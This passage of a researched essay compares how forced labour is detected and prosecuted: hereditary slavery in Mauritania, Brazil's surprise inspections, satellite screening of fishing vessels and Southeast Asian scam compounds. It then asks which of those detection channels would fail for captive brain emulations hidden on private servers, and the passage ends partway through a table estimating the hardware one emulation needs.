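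The total of 116 convictions is almost ten times as many as the State Department's reports record for hereditary slavery in five years. Both figures can be right, because the submission treats slavery and trafficking together and gives neither the years nor the offences. The 116 may include traffickers who forced children to beg or women into prostitution, and the submission doesn't show how many of those convicted held a hereditary slave.

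The two accounts also differ on whether the state supports victims in court. The Government of Mauritania says its human rights commissioner has acted as a civil party, which means joining a criminal case to claim damages. The US State Department says the commissioner could also start cases on behalf of slaves but reportedly didn't. Again, both may be true, since joining a case is easier than starting one.

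According to the State Department's reports, some local officials deny that hereditary slavery exists, and some senior ones accuse charities of inventing or exaggerating cases. They are right to a small extent, since some accusations will be false, and courts acquitted four of the nine defendants in the year to March 2024. ENACT's *Africa Organised Crime Index 2025* (2025) also reports signs of a shift from hereditary slavery to other forms. But the government's own committee identified 30 hereditary slaves in a single year, so its officials can't all believe that the practice is gone.

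### Activists in prison

The best-known anti-slavery group in Mauritania is the Initiative for the Resurgence of the Abolitionist Movement (IRA). Its leader, Biram Dah Abeid, is an opposition member of parliament. In 2026 courts sentenced two lawmakers allied with the IRA and three of its officials to four years in prison each. None of the five was convicted of an offence described as anti-slavery work, so the charges need careful interpretation.

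The court sentenced the lawmakers, Marieme Cheikh Dieng and Ghamou Achour, on 4 May. The Associated Press reports two charges over social media posts, "attacking the symbols of the state" and calling for gatherings that would undermine public security. The women had called for the president's removal and accused the justice system of treating Black citizens and the descendants of slaves as second-class. Their lawyers confirmed the verdict, but the agency doesn't report whether the court upheld both charges.

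The three officials, El Hadj El Id, Abdallahi Abou Diop and Bounass Hmeida, were sentenced on 13 August after about six months in jail. CRIDEM's *Mauritanie : trois militants des droits de l’Homme membres de l’IRA condamnés* traces the case to February, when IRA reported a suspected case of slavery, but does not name the offence. In a statement printed in L'Authentic's *Les défenseurs des droits de l’homme en danger en Mauritanie*, Abeid says the court applied article 24 of the cybercrime law, which punishes taking and publishing pictures of people without their knowledge and with intent to harm. By his account, the officials had filmed an interview with a child they believed to be a slave, and gave the recording to the prosecutor with their complaint.

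Abeid leads the organisation and is a political opponent of the president, so his account is partisan. A court could also have a proper reason to punish somebody for publishing a film of a child. But Abeid says the officials gave the film to the prosecutor as evidence, and if they did, a four-year sentence is a strange response. L'Authentic adds that the authorities have never acted against the people whom IRA accused of holding the child.

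The two sets of convictions seem to stem from the same case. MENA Rights Group's *Mauritania responds to its fourth Universal Periodic Review* reports that police arrested the lawmakers after they spoke out against the detention of anti-slavery activists, including the journalist Warda Ahmed Souleymane. L'Authentic reports that Souleymane was jailed in the same case as the IRA officials and was still awaiting trial in August. If so, one report of a possible child slave led to prison terms for five people, none of whom was the alleged master. Meanwhile, the government told the United Nations that it accepted 229 of the review's 271 recommendations, including some on protecting human rights defenders.

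### Was slavery hidden, or did officials ignore it?

A state trying to enforce a ban on slavery may fail to find the victims, or it may find them and fail to prosecute the people who hold them.

Mauritania's failure to prosecute slavery is well documented. The US State Department reports that some police, prosecutors and investigating judges refused to pursue slavery cases. Local authorities urged victims and their families to settle through mediation, and some prosecutors encouraged them to withdraw complaints for a little money. When officials did investigate, they often interviewed the victim and the accused together, which puts heavy pressure on the victim to retract. Defendants frequently left for a neighbouring country before trial. In all these cases, the authorities already knew about the alleged slave.

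The figures also suggest that a lack of known victims was not what held prosecutors back. In the year to March 2024 the government identified no hereditary slaves itself and relied mostly on charities to report them, yet it prosecuted nine people. The next year it identified 30 slaves and prosecuted nobody. If a lack of known victims had been the obstacle, finding 30 should have led to more trials, either that year or the next. The numbers are small, and several of the 30 may have had the same master, but one master would have been enough for a trial.

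However, observers will always know more about official failures than about hidden cases, and may blame officials too much as a result. When a prosecutor drops a case, observers can find a complaint, a disappointed family and perhaps an angry charity, but they have no evidence of a slave in a remote camp whom nobody has ever reported.

The failure to find victims affects more people than the failure to prosecute. Even if only a tenth of the 149,000 people in modern slavery are hereditary slaves, the 30 whom the government identified would be about one in 500 of them. Prosecuting every known master would still leave almost all hereditary slaves enslaved.

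But the government can fail to find slaves who aren't hidden. The US State Department says that officials did not adequately screen the well-known communities with a history of slavery, and that inspectors lacked the capacity to monitor the kind of work that slaves do. Families also have good reason not to come forward. ENACT describes reporting slavery as dangerous for victims and human rights organisations. A neighbour who has seen prosecutors drop one complaint, and people go to prison for making another, will probably not make a third, so some victims are not found because officials failed to prosecute earlier cases.

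Concealment in the strict sense, where nobody outside the household knows, must account for some of the rest. It is most likely among servants in private houses and herders far from any town. Nobody knows how many people are hidden in this way. Finding out would require prosecuting every known case for several years, protecting the people who report them, and counting the new reports. Mauritania has not tried this. From the record, I think official inaction did more than secrecy to prolong slavery.

 

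This weakens Mauritania as evidence for the concealment argument. The ban failed for decades even though the slaves were often in plain view of people who could have acted. A private server might be much harder to see into than a herder's camp, but a law protecting emulated minds might also fail for the same reason as Mauritania's, because the officials responsible don't much want to enforce it.

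The record suggests that a freedom law would need to let outsiders file complaints and to protect people who gather evidence. The 2007 law relied on slaves to start their own cases, and an emulation whose owner controls its every connection would be even less able to do so than an illiterate herder. An activist who copied files from a private server to prove that it held a captive emulation would probably break laws against unauthorised computer access, and a prosecutor who preferred to leave the owner alone could charge the activist instead.

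## Where does forced labour hide, and what brings it to light?

Many of Mauritania's slaves herd animals in view of their neighbours. Employers elsewhere often hide forced workers in private houses, on isolated farms, far out at sea or inside walled compounds. Outsiders have found forced workers in all four places, by different means.

### Servants in private homes

A live-in domestic worker may have no colleagues or customers, so an employer who takes her phone and locks the door can cut her off almost completely. ILO (2017) estimated that 67 million people did domestic work, about 80% of them women. Some 11.5 million were international migrants, whose right to stay in the country may depend on the employer. Eight in ten domestic workers have informal jobs, so inspectors often have no contract or payroll record showing that a house is a workplace. According to the global estimates for 2021,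 about 1.4 million domestic workers were in forced labour, or around 2% of all domestic workers, compared with 0.35% of the world's population.

The law adds to the isolation. The ILO's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947 lets inspectors enter a factory or shop at any hour without warning. Most countries protect the home much more strongly. Police usually need a judge's warrant to search one, and a labour inspector rarely has more power than the police. (The same protection would normally cover a computer in the basement.)

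The ILO tried to reconcile inspection with privacy in its *Domestic Workers Convention, 2011 (No. 189)*. Article 17 requires ratifying states to create a complaints procedure and to provide for inspections and penalties suited to domestic work. Under Article 17(3), these measures must set out when inspectors may enter a household, "having due respect for privacy", but only as far as national law allows. A state whose constitution forbids such visits could therefore ratify the convention and still forbid them. By 2017 only 24 states had ratified it, though more than 70 had taken some step to protect domestic workers.

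Some countries that allow inspectors to enter homes involve a court in the decision. Under Uruguay's 2006 law on domestic work, inspectors who suspect a breach can ask a court for an order to inspect the home, and must report back to the court within 48 hours. In South Africa, an inspector needs either the occupier's consent or written permission from the Labour Court, which decides based on a sworn statement of why entry is necessary. Irish inspectors have instead written to the employer first and offered to meet somewhere else. This respects the employer's privacy but gives an abusive employer time to prepare.

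Before allowing a home inspection, a judge will want a reason to suspect that particular house, and the reason has to come from someone who already knows something about what goes on inside. An inspection can therefore confirm a suspicion but will rarely raise one. In Brazil, Madalena Gordiano worked unpaid for members of one family for 38 years, starting when she was eight. She slipped notes under neighbours' doors asking for money to buy soap. The neighbours alerted the authorities, and inspectors freed her in 2020.

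### Unannounced visits in Brazil

Brazil's government acknowledged in 1995 that slavery persisted in the country, and the labour ministry set up the Mobile Inspection Special Group to look for it. In those years the inspectors found most victims on cattle ranches, on farms and in charcoal camps, according to SINAIT, the labour inspectors' union. These workers were hard to find because a ranch might be a day's drive from the nearest town, the owner might control the only road, and he might know the local inspector.

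The group's coordinators plan its visits from the capital, so that a landowner's friends in local government don't hear of them. Inspectors arrive unannounced with armed police, prosecutors and public defenders. The police are there partly for protection. In 2004 gunmen murdered three labour inspectors and their driver near the town of Unaí. On site, the inspectors interview workers away from the employer, look at where they sleep and what they drink, and check the employer's record of their debts. If conditions amount to slavery under Brazilian law, the inspectors end the employment and order the employer to pay what he owes. Prosecutors can then sue for damages.

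Inspectors have freed more than 68,000 people in this way since 1995, according to Brasil de Fato (2025). The figures for the last three full years come from the conference paper *Thirty years of combating slave labor in Brazil* (2025), SINAIT, and Sinimbú's *Urban activity accounted for most slave labor in Brazil last year* (2026).

| Year | People freed | Share in towns |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | more than 3,240 | – |
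| 2024 | 2,186 | 30% |
| 2025 | 2,772 | 68% |

The number of people freed in towns almost tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 660 to 1,880, while the number in the countryside fell from about 1,530 to 890. The change probably reflects where inspectors went more than where slavery was, since slavery is unlikely to have shifted that much within a year. A few large sites can also swing the total. In 2025, inspectors freed 586 workers in Porto Alegre do Norte, equal to about a fifth of that year's total. Recruiters had found most of these men in the poorer north-east. Some paid for their own travel and food, while others had the cost deducted from their first wages.

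The number of people rescued varies by place as well as over time. According to the federal prosecution service (MPF), Minas Gerais accounted for 43% of the 479 people freed in the sixth of Brazil's big joint rescue operations. The state has about a tenth of the country's population.

A surprise visit usually starts with a tip, and Brazil's national hotline is evidently far more useful than Mauritania's. It received a record 4,516 reports of slavery-like conditions in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to Freedom Fund (2026), a charity that finances anti-slavery groups. That implies just under 4,000 reports in 2024, when inspectors made 1,035 visits, or roughly one for every four reports. Some reports will have been duplicates or too vague to act on, but inspectors had plenty of leads.

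Inspectors also seem to free fewer people per operation than they used to. MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025) reports that about 8,400 operations had freed some 65,500 people since 1995, or nearly eight per operation. In 2024, inspectors freed fewer than two per operation, based on the ministry's early count of 2,004 people. They may be answering more complaints about small workplaces, or they may more often arrive and find nothing.

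Brazil also publishes a register of employers whom inspectors have caught using slave labour, known as the "Dirty List". The ministry adds a name once the employer has exhausted his administrative appeals, and the name normally stays for two years. Banks and buyers consult the list, so an employer on it may lose credit and customers even without a criminal conviction. That gives employers a strong reason to lobby against it. In 2025 a ministerial decision removed companies from the list. Labour inspectors resigned in protest, and inspections stopped for a time. Freedom Fund calls the episode the worst blow to anti-slavery policy since the list began.

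The method finds only a small part of the problem. Walk Free's index puts about 1.05 million people in modern slavery in Brazil, so the 2,772 freed in 2025 would be about one in 380. The comparison is loose because Walk Free includes forced marriages, while Brazilian law also counts degrading conditions and exhausting hours as slavery, even if the worker could leave. Too few rescues lead to an offender being sentenced. The US State Department has urged Brazil to improve how the mobile group collects evidence, prosecute more labour traffickers and finish their trials faster.

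### Fishing vessels

A ship at sea is harder to visit than a ranch. Captains can stay out for months or even years by transferring their catch to a carrier ship and taking food and fuel from it, so the crew may go all that time without reaching a port where they could escape. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that tracks vessels by satellite, cites an estimate of 128,000 fishers in forced labour. In its *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, the non-profit's data scientist says the industry has almost no labour inspections.

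Journalists uncovered some of the most important cases. In 2015, Associated Press reporters found captive fishermen in the Indonesian island village of Benjina. They used satellite signals to follow a cargo ship carrying the men's catch to Thailand, then traced the fish to companies that supplied American supermarkets. Their work led to the release of more than 2,000 men.

An investigation like that takes many months and covers a few ships. In *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor* (2021), McDonald, Costello and colleagues tried to screen thousands of ships at once. Many large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transmitter, which broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up the signals, so anyone with the data can see where a ship has been.

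McDonald and colleagues consulted campaigners and journalists' investigations to learn which kinds of behaviour might accompany forced labour. From this they drew up 27 features, such as engine power, hours of fishing per day, distance from port, number of voyages and gaps in the AIS signal. They calculated these for 16,261 longliners, trawlers and squid jiggers (boats that fish for squid at night) in each year of operation from 2012 to 2018. They also collected 193 reports of forced labour on particular ships. Only 58 of those ships had sent enough signals to follow, and matching each report to a year left little more than 20 usable examples.

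There was no public list of ships known to be free of forced labour, so the researchers used positive-unlabelled learning, which needs only some known cases and a large group whose status is unknown. A program takes the known cases and a random sample of the other ships, finds the features that best separate them, and repeats this with many different samples. It then averages each ship's scores and labels those above a chosen threshold as high-risk.

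Between 14% and 26% of the vessels, or 2,300 to 4,200 ships, were high-risk in at least one year. The researchers estimated that 57,000 to 100,000 people worked on these ships, but this is not an estimate of the number of victims. The high-risk share varied by type of vessel, from 1–4% of trawlers to 33–60% of longliners and 45–94% of squid jiggers.

Swartz and colleagues (2021), in *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a 'proof of concept'*, objected to the small dataset, the assumptions and the way McDonald's team had validated the model, and warned that the results might misinform policy. Their complaint about validation is serious. McDonald's team tested the model on known cases that they had held back, and it identified at least 92% of them. But this doesn't show how many of the ships it flags are innocent, since a model that flagged every ship would identify 100% of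 the known cases. To find that out, the team would have needed a group of ships known to be innocent, or inspections of a sample of the flagged ones, and they had neither. The known cases also came mostly from fleets that journalists and charities had investigated, so the model may partly have learned to recognise those fleets.

In *Reply to Swartz et al*, McDonald, Costello and colleagues accepted that the data were thin and that the model needed further testing. They defended it as a tool for prediction, which doesn't have to explain why forced labour happens. An inspector can use a correlation to choose which ship to board first. This is a fair defence of using the model to rank ships, but not of using the 14–26% figure to measure how common forced labour is.

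Joo, McDonald and colleagues (2023) addressed some of the criticism in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries*, which listed six faults in the 2021 model, including the shortage of known cases and the lack of any test on ships free of forced labour. They collected 358 reports, matched 72 to tracking data, and obtained a confidential list of 53 vessels that had passed government labour inspections. The new version of the model flagged 89% of the reported cases and cleared 98% of the certified vessels. But all 53 certified vessels were trawlers, which the 2021 model almost never flagged, so the 98% figure is little evidence of how often the new version would wrongly flag longliners and squid jiggers.

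Joo and colleagues also stopped claiming to know what share of ships use forced labour, and estimated an upper limit instead. Let α be that share. Write f_p for the distribution of scores among ships with forced labour, f_n for the distribution among the rest, and f_u for the distribution in the whole fleet. Then

f_u = α × f_p + (1 − α) × f_n.

Since f_n can't be negative, α can't be larger than f_u / f_p at any score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the known forced-labour ships and 14% of the whole fleet score above 0.9. If α were 40%, forced-labour ships scoring above 0.9 would make up 20% of the fleet, but only 14% of the fleet scores that high. So α can be at most 0.14 / 0.5, or 28%.

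Joo and colleagues calculated a limit of about 28% from the real data. This limit holds only if the reported ships are typical of all ships that use forced labour. If reporters had mainly found the most extreme cases, and only a quarter of all forced-labour ships scored above 0.9, the limit in the example would rise to 56%.

Many ships don't broadcast at all. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* cites a review in which only about a quarter of some 200 vessels with reported forced labour used AIS. Radar satellites can detect them through cloud and darkness, but a ship's position at one moment reveals much less than a year of its movements.

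So far these methods produce lists of ships to inspect. Even a direct report often changes little. Thirteen of 23 vessels with reported forced labour were still operating in 2018, and only four of the 193 reports that McDonald and colleagues collected mentioned a conviction.

### Online-scam compounds

A fishing crew's catch must eventually reach a port, but forced workers in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia produce only messages and calls, sent over the internet. They pose as lovers, investment advisers or officials to persuade strangers abroad to send money. Strangers who complain to the police expose the fraud but not the forced labour, because they have no way of knowing that the scammer was a prisoner.

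*A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026), a report by the UN human rights office, estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in these operations. AP (2026) gives an estimate of 100,000 for Cambodia alone. Some workers expected to commit fraud, but most of them didn't expect to be locked in. The UN office interviewed 19 survivors and drew on statements from dozens more. Survivors described confiscated passports, working days of more than 16 hours, and beatings or hours immersed in water tanks for missing a target. Compounds sometimes sold workers to one another.

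Some of these compounds cover more than 500 acres and have high walls, armed guards, supermarkets and casinos. Outsiders could see the compounds but could not easily tell whether the people inside were free to leave, and in some places the officials who could have checked were taking money from the operators. Much smaller operations in hotels, gated houses and single flats are physically better hidden.

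Survivors supplied most of what is known about how workers were treated. Operators who wanted a ransom also made video calls so that relatives could watch the torture, which created witnesses in countries the operators didn't control. In August 2025 the discovery of a young South Korean's body, with evidence that his captors had tortured him to death, drew international attention to Cambodia.

Satellite images helped to locate the sites and, together with reports from the ground, show that 74% of known compounds are in the Mekong region. After Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to compounds across the border in Myanmar, operators apparently switched to Starlink, a satellite internet service, and dozens of its receivers were found in compounds in the border district of Myawaddy. Satellite images can show where a compound is and how it grows, but they can't show which of the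 people inside are prisoners.

Investigators also traced the money. Operators typically pass the proceeds through other people's bank accounts, convert the money into cryptocurrency and use brokers to bring it back into the banking system. Sources cited by OHCHR estimate the industry's profits at about $64 billion a year, or more than $200,000 for each of the estimated 300,000 workers. Sums of that size are hard to handle in cash, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer in a public ledger. In October 2025 the United States indicted Chen Zhi, the founder of Cambodia's Prince Holding Group, and seized 127,000 bitcoins worth $14 billion. Cambodia later arrested and deported him.

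The money trail can also lead to victims, because operators forced some workers to open the bank accounts that received the proceeds. One Thai woman faced criminal charges over her account even after her rescue.

Raids have freed many people. About 7,000 left compounds on the Thai–Myanmar border in just over two weeks in February 2025. Cambodia's campaign was larger, and by August 2026 the government had counted more than 700 closed compounds and over 3,400 suspects awaiting trial, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). Two months later, official totals had reached 972 sites, 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention and 23,760 foreigners sent home since July 2025, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026).

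CyberScamMonitor, a watchdog that tracks the industry, had confirmed only 182 sites in Cambodia and had evidence of about 300. The government may be counting individual flats or separate buildings, or exaggerating its success. If its figure is roughly right and covers comparable sites, the best outside observers had missed two-thirds of them.

The raids did much less to identify victims or punish the people in charge. AP reports that tens of thousands of workers ended up on the streets, many unable to afford a flight home, and that hundreds were still stranded in November 2026. The Cambodian government says it screens everyone to separate victims from perpetrators, but it gave no evidence, and a charity that investigates trafficking told AP it had seen no adequate screening. The government also hasn't shown that it is acting against the politicians and businesspeople who, according to the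 US Congress, helped the industry.

Survivors told the UN office that operators often knew about raids in advance, moved workers to other buildings and kept them quiet until the police had gone. Compounds often reopened or moved after a raid, with new recruits replacing those who had left. In Myawaddy, for example, Myanmar's army raided three more compounds on 27 November 2026, almost two years after the mass release in February 2025, and detained over 150 workers. Another 41 escaped across the river into Thailand, where the authorities arrested them, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026).

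### Five channels of detection

Outsiders learned of forced workers in these four settings through five channels: the victim's escape or complaint, a witness, a surprise visit, a physical trace, and a trail of money or goods. UNODC's *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2022* gives some idea of how much each contributes. It used summaries of 800 court cases decided between 2012 and 2020 to record how the authorities learned of the trafficking.

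| Channel | Share of court cases | Can it show that the work is forced? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's escape or complaint | 41% | Yes, if officials believe the victim |
| Witness | 11% | Sometimes |
| Surprise visit | part of 28% | Yes, if inspectors can talk to workers alone |
| Physical trace | part of 28% | Rarely |
| Trail of money or goods | part of 28% | Rarely |

Law enforcement located the victims in 28% of cases, but the published shares don't separate chance visits from financial investigations. The remaining 20% of cases fall outside these groups. UNODC concludes that most victims rescue themselves, but self-rescue accounts for 41% of all cases and is a majority, just over half, only if that 20% is left out.

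Even 41% may be too high for forced labour. The cases include sexual exploitation, and courts are more likely to hear a case if a victim has come forward and will testify. Most importantly, court cases omit prisoners whom nobody finds, so escape is important partly because the other ways of finding victims work badly.

The 11% figure for witnesses is probably too low, because when a neighbour's call sends the police to a house, the court file may well credit the police. Witnesses matter most when the victim can't leave but can reach somebody, as Gordiano did with her notes. The operators of scam compounds controlled almost every part of their workers' lives, but even they created witnesses when they demanded ransoms.

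Surprise visits work much better for confirming suspected forced labour than for finding unsuspected cases. Brazilian inspectors free nearly all the people in the official totals on such visits, but they receive far more leads from the hotline than they have time to follow up. Visits also fail easily. A judge may refuse a warrant for a private house, and one corrupt policeman can ruin a raid on a compound holding thousands of people by phoning ahead to warn it.

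Investigators can search for physical traces over a wider area than for any other kind of evidence, because satellites can watch an entire ocean or border region without anyone's permission. These traces have been most useful for deciding where to look. In Benjina, though, the satellite signals were useful because reporters had already met the captive men and knew which ship carried their fish.

Investigators can follow money or goods to the people who profit, even if no worker ever gets out. In the scam industry, this led American prosecutors to a man whom survivors may never have met. But it only works if the owner sells something. A household servant cooks and cleans for the people who hold her, so there are no sales to follow.

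## Which signs that expose human forced labour would an emulation lack?

An emulation on a private computer would show far fewer signs of captivity than a human worker. It doesn't eat or travel, so neighbours would have little to notice, and it could escape or complain only if its owner made a mistake. But computers can store evidence that a farm or a fishing boat can't, and an investigator who obtained the right machine might learn a great deal.

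### What becomes of the five channels

Victims brought the case to light in 41% of the court cases that UNODC analysed. UNODC's *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2024* (2024) counted victims rather than cases and gives lower shares: 32% of female victims and 25% of male victims came to light through their own action. By either count, escape and complaint are often how victims come to light. A person can escape through a door, but an emulation can leave only over a connection that its owner controls.

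Complaining is almost as hard, because everything an emulation sees, hears or says to anyone else passes through the owner's software. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book that forecasts an economy run by emulations, describes simulations that an emulation can't tell from reality. An owner could use one to stage a police visit, see which captives complained, and restore them to a state saved before the visit. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally, so a captive might keep quiet in front of a real inspector.

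Restoring an earlier state also makes repeated escape attempts much less useful. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. A human prisoner who tries ten times has a 65% chance of escaping (1 − 0.9^10), even without learning from the failures. An emulation that starts again from the same state will tend to make the same attempt, and after the first failure the owner knows what to expect, so its overall chance may stay close to 10%.

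Some complaints could still get out. An emulated worker whose output goes to customers could try to hide a message in it, much like Madalena Gordiano's notes to her neighbours. To prevent this, the owner would have to check all the output first, and if the work is hard enough to need a human mind, the owner may not understand it well enough to spot the message.

Forced labour by an emulation would have fewer witnesses. In UNODC's court cases, relatives sometimes raised the alarm, especially when the victim was a girl. But if a thief copies an emulation's file, the original carries on with its life, so its family would not notice anyone missing. The most likely witnesses would be people close to the owner, such as a technician, a business partner or a former spouse, and an owner who works alone may have none.

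A surprise visit would also reveal less. An inspector would see a metal box, and could talk to an emulation only through the software on it. The computer would still use electricity and give off heat, but how noticeable these are depends on how much hardware an emulation needs. There would be payments to trace only if the owner sold something.

Victims, relatives and strangers took the first step in about 60% of UNODC's cases. Governments now identify about one victim for every 410 people in private forced labour outside the sex industry. As a rough estimate, if 60% of those identifications disappeared and nothing replaced them, governments would identify about one in 1,000. The real loss would probably be larger, since many police investigations also begin with a tip.

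### One theft, many captives

Someone who steals an emulation's file can run as many copies as the hardware allows, all with the same skills, whereas a kidnapper gets only one worker from each kidnapping. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that if even one productive emulation were enslaved, "copies of it could fill a whole slave sector". He was assuming that slavery was legal, and argued that demand for slave labour would then matter much more than the supply of slaves. A ban would add the risk of punishment, but a thief could still make many workers from one file.

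Suppose a million emulations live freely, and security is so good that thieves have only a one in a million chance of stealing any given one each year. Thieves would still steal about one emulation a year on average, and the chance of at least one theft in ten years is more than 99.99%. Kidnappers who took humans at the same rate would capture about one person a year from a population of a million, but thieves can copy a stolen emulation. If each thief runs 10,000 copies, there would be an average of 10,000 new captives a year.

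Each emulation may also have many files to protect, and a thief would need only one. According to Hanson, emulations could save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, or about 105,000 times a year. He expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" as a route to slavery and torture, and thinks they would have many ways to guard against it. Governments might prevent more slavery by helping emulations guard against theft than by searching for captives afterwards.

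*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests banning attempts to simulate living people without their consent. Such a ban could give the original a right to complain even if the courts didn't recognise the copy as a person, though the original would first have to find out that the copy existed. The paper also raises the possibility of letting digital people sue humans, which would be of little use to an emulation that couldn't contact a court.

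Forced labour is normally harder to hide when there are more captives. If 200 human workers each have an independent 1% chance of getting word out in a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. Copies of an emulation that begin with the same memories and face the same software will tend to succeed or fail together, so adding more of them increases the owner's risk much less.

### A thousand years between inspections

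If inspectors visit once a year, a captive emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 years between visits. Hanson expects this to be a typical speed for working emulations.

| Delay | Calendar time | Time for the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector waits at the door | 20 minutes | 2 weeks |
| A judge considers a warrant | 2 days | 5½ years |
| Inspectors visit once a year | 1 year | 1,000 years |
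| A forced-labour case goes from discovery to conviction | over 3 years | over 3,000 years |

The last row uses UNODC's average for human trafficking cases, which comes from only 38 forced-labour cases. Discovery is also slow, as convicted traffickers in UNODC's earlier collection of court cases had been active for an average of 15 to 42 months, depending on how they were organised. If inspectors visit a human worker once a year, they would have to visit a captive running at this speed about every 8 hours and 46 minutes to see it once per year of its own time.

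On the same hardware, running emulations faster makes each captive suffer for longer but does not increase the total amount of forced labour. Hanson says the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so hardware that runs one at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 1,000 at human speed. Either way, the owner gets 1,000 years of work in a calendar year. If the police arrive after six months, the single fast emulation has served 500 years, whereas each of the 1,000 slower ones has served half a year.

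The fast emulation might not remember those years. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience and to stop being competitive within a few centuries of their own time, so an owner who wanted good workers would restore a younger saved state. An owner might even reset the emulation at the end of each of its days, so that it lived the same first day about 365,000 times in a calendar year. If an inspector asked how long it had been there, it would honestly answer that it had arrived that morning.

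A captive emulation could try to check the date against a public ledger such as a blockchain. It would post a message and see whether other computers added many entries afterwards, which would be expensive to fake. But the owner could keep the emulation offline. The emulation would then know something was wrong but could not tell anyone.

### Evidence that software can preserve

Human victims forget details, and a defence lawyer can exploit this when a case takes years to reach court. A saved state contains everything the emulation remembered at that moment. If a state was saved every five minutes, an investigator can start the one saved just after an alleged threat and ask the emulation what happened. The investigator could also rerun the events from a saved state, but that would put the emulation through the abuse again.

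However, owners decide which states to keep. To reset a worker, an owner needs only a state saved before the worker was mistreated. If investigators found only that state, the emulation could not testify about the mistreatment, because it would not remember any. The computer's logs might provide the missing evidence, because they can record when a program started, how long it ran and who started it. They could show that an apparently unused file had run hundreds of thousands of times. But the logs would have to be complete, and the owner of a private computer may be able to alter them.

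A rescued emulation could also help free the others. In the 407 cases UNODC examined, a human victim who reached the authorities could help them identify one or two other victims on average, while an operation that officials started themselves identified four or five. A raid on a server could find every copy stored there. Even if some copies were on another machine, the rescued one would share their memories up to the moment of copying, and might remember the owner's name and plans for them.

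The rescued copy would have to infer from its own treatment how the others were treated after that moment. The inference is reasonable if the owner ran them all in the same way, but a court might not accept it. In *Rules*, the part of his book about law, Hanson notes that present rules of evidence exclude hearsay and statistical inferences about members of groups. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of a paper by Anders Sandberg, lists the legal status and personal identity of parallel emulations among the unresolved questions. Until courts settle them, a defence lawyer could argue that the rescued copy can testify only about its own captivity.

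### Hanson's proposals for law enforcement

Hanson thinks that law would be easier to enforce among emulations in several ways, including through mind-reading. If two emulations put matching parts of their brains into matching states, one could read the surface of the other's thoughts, and courts could use this to judge pain, intent and lies. This would help a great deal in enforcing a freedom law, because proving that an emulation worked against its will means finding out what it felt and feared. But someone has to connect to the emulation first, so the police must already have found it and gained control of the hardware or the file.

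Hanson would also have investigators start a copy of the suspect archived just before the crime and question it about what the suspect knew and intended. This works only if the suspect is an emulation, since a human owner has no saved states, and only if the suspect hasn't destroyed the archive. A law against copying emulations without their consent would also need an exception for criminal investigations.

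His most promising idea is for an emulated police officer to make a temporary copy of itself, which reads somebody's private data in isolation and in as much detail as it likes. If the copy finds nothing illegal, it reports only that and then ceases to exist. An honest owner would lose very little privacy, which removes much of the reason for keeping labour inspectors out of private homes.

It is hard to decide where to run the police copy. If it runs on the owner's computer, the owner controls what it sees, as with the captives, and could even keep a copy of the officer. If it runs on a police computer, the owner has to hand over the data, and the police need a way to know that nothing is missing. The owner also has to trust the police to erase the copy and let out nothing but the result. A clean result is hard to check later, because the copy that gave it no longer exists. If the officer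 was corrupt, or the owner fooled it, people may never find out.

The officer would also have to accept that its copy would live for perhaps an hour. Hanson expects emulations to see this as choosing not to remember part of their lives rather than as death. Legislators who had just outlawed deleting unwilling emulations might want better proof that the copy still agreed at the end.

All these methods help after the police have reached a computer, or at least know that it exists, so none of them would reveal a server that nobody had reported. Hanson also mentions wider surveillance as a help to law enforcement, but acknowledges that regulating copying worldwide would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

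He also describes a society of mostly emulations, in which the law's "reasonable person" would probably be an emulation. Its citizens would fear the theft of their own minds, and he expects mind-theft to provoke moral outrage and charity campaigns. Human voters and police would have less to fear, and might neglect a freedom law as Mauritania's officials neglected theirs.

### Work for sale and captives kept for amusement

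An owner who sells the work of hidden emulations has to deal with customers, who receive the work, pay for it and keep the invoices. A tax inspector might notice that a firm with two employees produces as much work as fifty people would. Copies of one mind would also share habits and make similar mistakes, so the person who was copied might recognise her own style in a report she had never written.

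These signs suggest that somebody or something did the work, but customers may not be able to tell whether a captive emulation or an ordinary AI system did it. The firm with two employees would presumably say that it used AI. If it claimed to rent the system, an investigator could check with the supplier, but a firm that used its own computers would have no supplier.

Emulations kept for their owner's amusement would have no customers, invoices or output to expose them. The closest human case is a servant in a private house, such as Gordiano, but she still had neighbours and needed supplies like soap. An emulation needs only a working computer, and an owner who wants a victim rather than an income has no reason to let any data leave it. The owner still has to obtain the file, however. If it came from a dealer in stolen copies, the dealer's records could lead the police to many owners at once.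 If the owner stole it without help, the best hope of discovery may be that the owner tells somebody.

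## How much hardware would hidden emulations need, and could it be found?

An owner can hide an emulation only if nobody notices the computer running it. On today's chips, emulating one human would probably take a data centre large enough for satellites to spot, so nobody could hide a large workforce. This protection will last only as long as emulations need that much hardware.

### Computing for one emulation

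Researchers often measure large computers in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. It performs about 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second at the precision AI uses, and it has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. With its share of cooling and other equipment, it draws about one kilowatt, so 10,000 of them draw 10 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

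The number of chips an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates for several levels of detail. The table shows four of these levels for a human brain running at normal speed, with the number of H100s needed to perform the operations and to hold the data.

| Level of detail | Operations a second | H100s for processing | Memory (terabytes) | H100s for memory |
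|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 50 | 625 |
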